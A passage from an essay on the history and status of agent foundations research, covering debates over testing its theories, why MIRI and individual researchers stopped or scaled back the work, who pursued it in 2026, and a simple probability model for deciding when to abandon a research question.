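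Another commenter, aysja, listed ideas that began with philosophical or mathematical reasoning, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity, and noted that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that the successful physical theories survived because people checked them against observations. Altair then explained that "experiments" had meant something narrow, such as training a neural network, and that Altair had not ruled out all contact with reality. After more than three years, Altair still had no theory with claims strong enough to test, and would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

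Cole Wyeth gave an example of a test that researchers could run now. Theorists of ideal learning use a "universal" distribution, which covers every pattern a computer could generate and favours the simple ones. Wyeth had predicted that large language models without special training would do reasonably well at predicting data drawn from it, and reported that they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection to theory very loose, and a correct prediction of this kind doesn't settle any of the puzzles about choice.

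A theory of how real agents behave must eventually be tested against observations. But many questions in agent foundations concern what an agent should do, and experiments can settle only part of the answer. An experiment can show which of two agents ends up richer in Newcomb's problem, but not whether a person who has seen a coin land tails should care about the money they would have won on heads. A question can therefore be well-posed even if no experiment could answer it. Still, researchers in agent foundations lack one of the ways researchers in other fields discover their mistakes, so they should rely more on proofs and varied examples.

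Ngo also joined the discussion and reported having changed position "dramatically", to a view close to the realism that the 2018 essay doubted. Ngo now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Why people stopped

The reasons that leading researchers and institutions gave for leaving the field do not support treating their departures as a judgment on its questions. People may be drawn to that inference because the field has so few other ways to tell when a question has failed.

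Wei Dai has described moving from probability theory to decision theory, and then to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them. Decision theory had proved hard to finish, and it seemed to raise the more general question of what philosophers are doing when they work on it. Dai also thought it might be important for AI systems to be good at philosophy. These reasons suggest that decision theory is difficult and perhaps the wrong place to start, but Dai did not conclude that its questions were meaningless.

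MIRI's history is more complicated because it ran two research programmes at once. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013. In 2017 it began a second programme, which relied more on engineering and looked, among other things, for a more transparent alternative to the methods used to train neural networks. Soares wrote in 2018 that research on embedded agency remained a major focus alongside the new programme.

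MIRI scaled back the newer programme in *2020 Updates and Strategy*. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", but he did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He also argued that researchers had to solve the problem of aligning AI before anyone built a very capable system, so an approach that was too slow was not worth continuing, even if the theory was sound and the approach might eventually work.

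The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. When most of its researchers were polled the previous autumn, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

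MIRI parted ways with the agent foundations team that year. According to its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group. A reader asked why MIRI, which wanted to halt AI development, would not support the research that the halt was meant to make time for. A MIRI staff member answered that its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but personally considered the work beneficial. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become basic to discussions of agency.

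| Who | What they stopped or avoided | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Decision theory | It was hard to finish, and a more general question seemed more important |
| MIRI, 2020 | The programme begun in 2017 | Slow progress before a deadline |
| MIRI, 2024 | Support for the agent foundations team | Too little hope in the work, and a new focus on policy |
| Altair | Decision theory and game theory | Little personal interest, and others had already done much of the work |
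| Demski | The smoking lesion, for some years | The problem was inconsistent |

Only Demski dropped a problem because it was ill-posed, and Demski later returned to it with a definition of a calibrated problem. "Too little hope" could include doubts about whether the questions make sense, but MIRI has not said so, and its published reasons are mostly about time.

Losing institutional support can end research as effectively as a proof that its question is defective. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski describes spending much of the first half of that year on the decision about the team, and then on applying for grants and jobs. According to someone involved, a network set up to give the team's former members a new home received little money, so they were still applying for funding individually. That person at first opposed the split but came to think the team would be better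 off outside an organisation that had little hope for its work.

### Who was working on these questions in 2026

Research continued after the split, but no single large institution supported it. Demski published *Coherent Care* in 2026. According to LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, Kosoy worked on infra-Bayesian learning with Pathak and announced a paper on predicting sequences in April 2026. As MIRI moved away from the mathematical work, ALTER (2024), a nonprofit based in Israel, reported that its American sister project had hired two researchers for Kosoy's programme. Altair's group, Dovetail, uses mathematics to study the nature of AI agents. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025) addresses Altair's question about what sort of field this is.

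Others have worked on the same puzzles. In 2026 Neal and Sjölander wrote about Newcomb's problem and how to compare decision theories, Kendiukhov about what separates one theory from another, and Levine about the mathematics of programs that reason about each other. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent. They are a scattered group and do not all share MIRI's reasons for caring about the answers. That may help the field notice defective questions, since people with different aims will test an idea on different cases.

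### Two kinds of mistake

A researcher can spend years on a question that has no answer, or dismiss one that does. A long period without success can be evidence that the question is ill-posed, and that evidence is stronger the sooner researchers should have expected to succeed.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks a question is equally likely to be sound or defective, and that each year of work on a sound question has a 10% chance of solving it. After n years without a solution, the probability that the question is sound is

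0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1).

This is 37% after five years, 26% after ten and 11% after twenty. If a year's work on a sound question had a 30% chance of success, the probability would fall to 14% after only five years. Years of failure therefore count for much less when the question was always going to be hard. (The model treats each year as an independent attempt, which is generous to a researcher who keeps trying the same thing.)

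A deadline is a separate reason for stopping. Even if the researcher knew that the question was sound, the same 10% chance of solving it each year would leave a 39% chance of not solving it within nine years. Someone who needs the answer by then may reasonably choose other work without doubting that the question is sound.

Persisting with a defective question takes time and money, and in a field this small one person's time is a large share of the total. But the effort can still produce something useful, such as a proof that the requirements conflict. When researchers dismiss a sound question, nobody knows what the abandoned work would have found, so they are likely to underestimate the harm of dismissing questions too early. Mathematicians, for example, neglected ill-posed problems for nearly half a century before Tikhonov showed how to solve many of them.

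Looking for a missing detail or a contradiction in a formalisation usually takes much less work than looking for a solution, so it makes sense to do it early and again after each failed repair. Researchers who drop a formalisation should also record why. If they ran out of money, the work can resume when someone provides more, but if they found a defect, anyone who returns to the question needs to know what it was.
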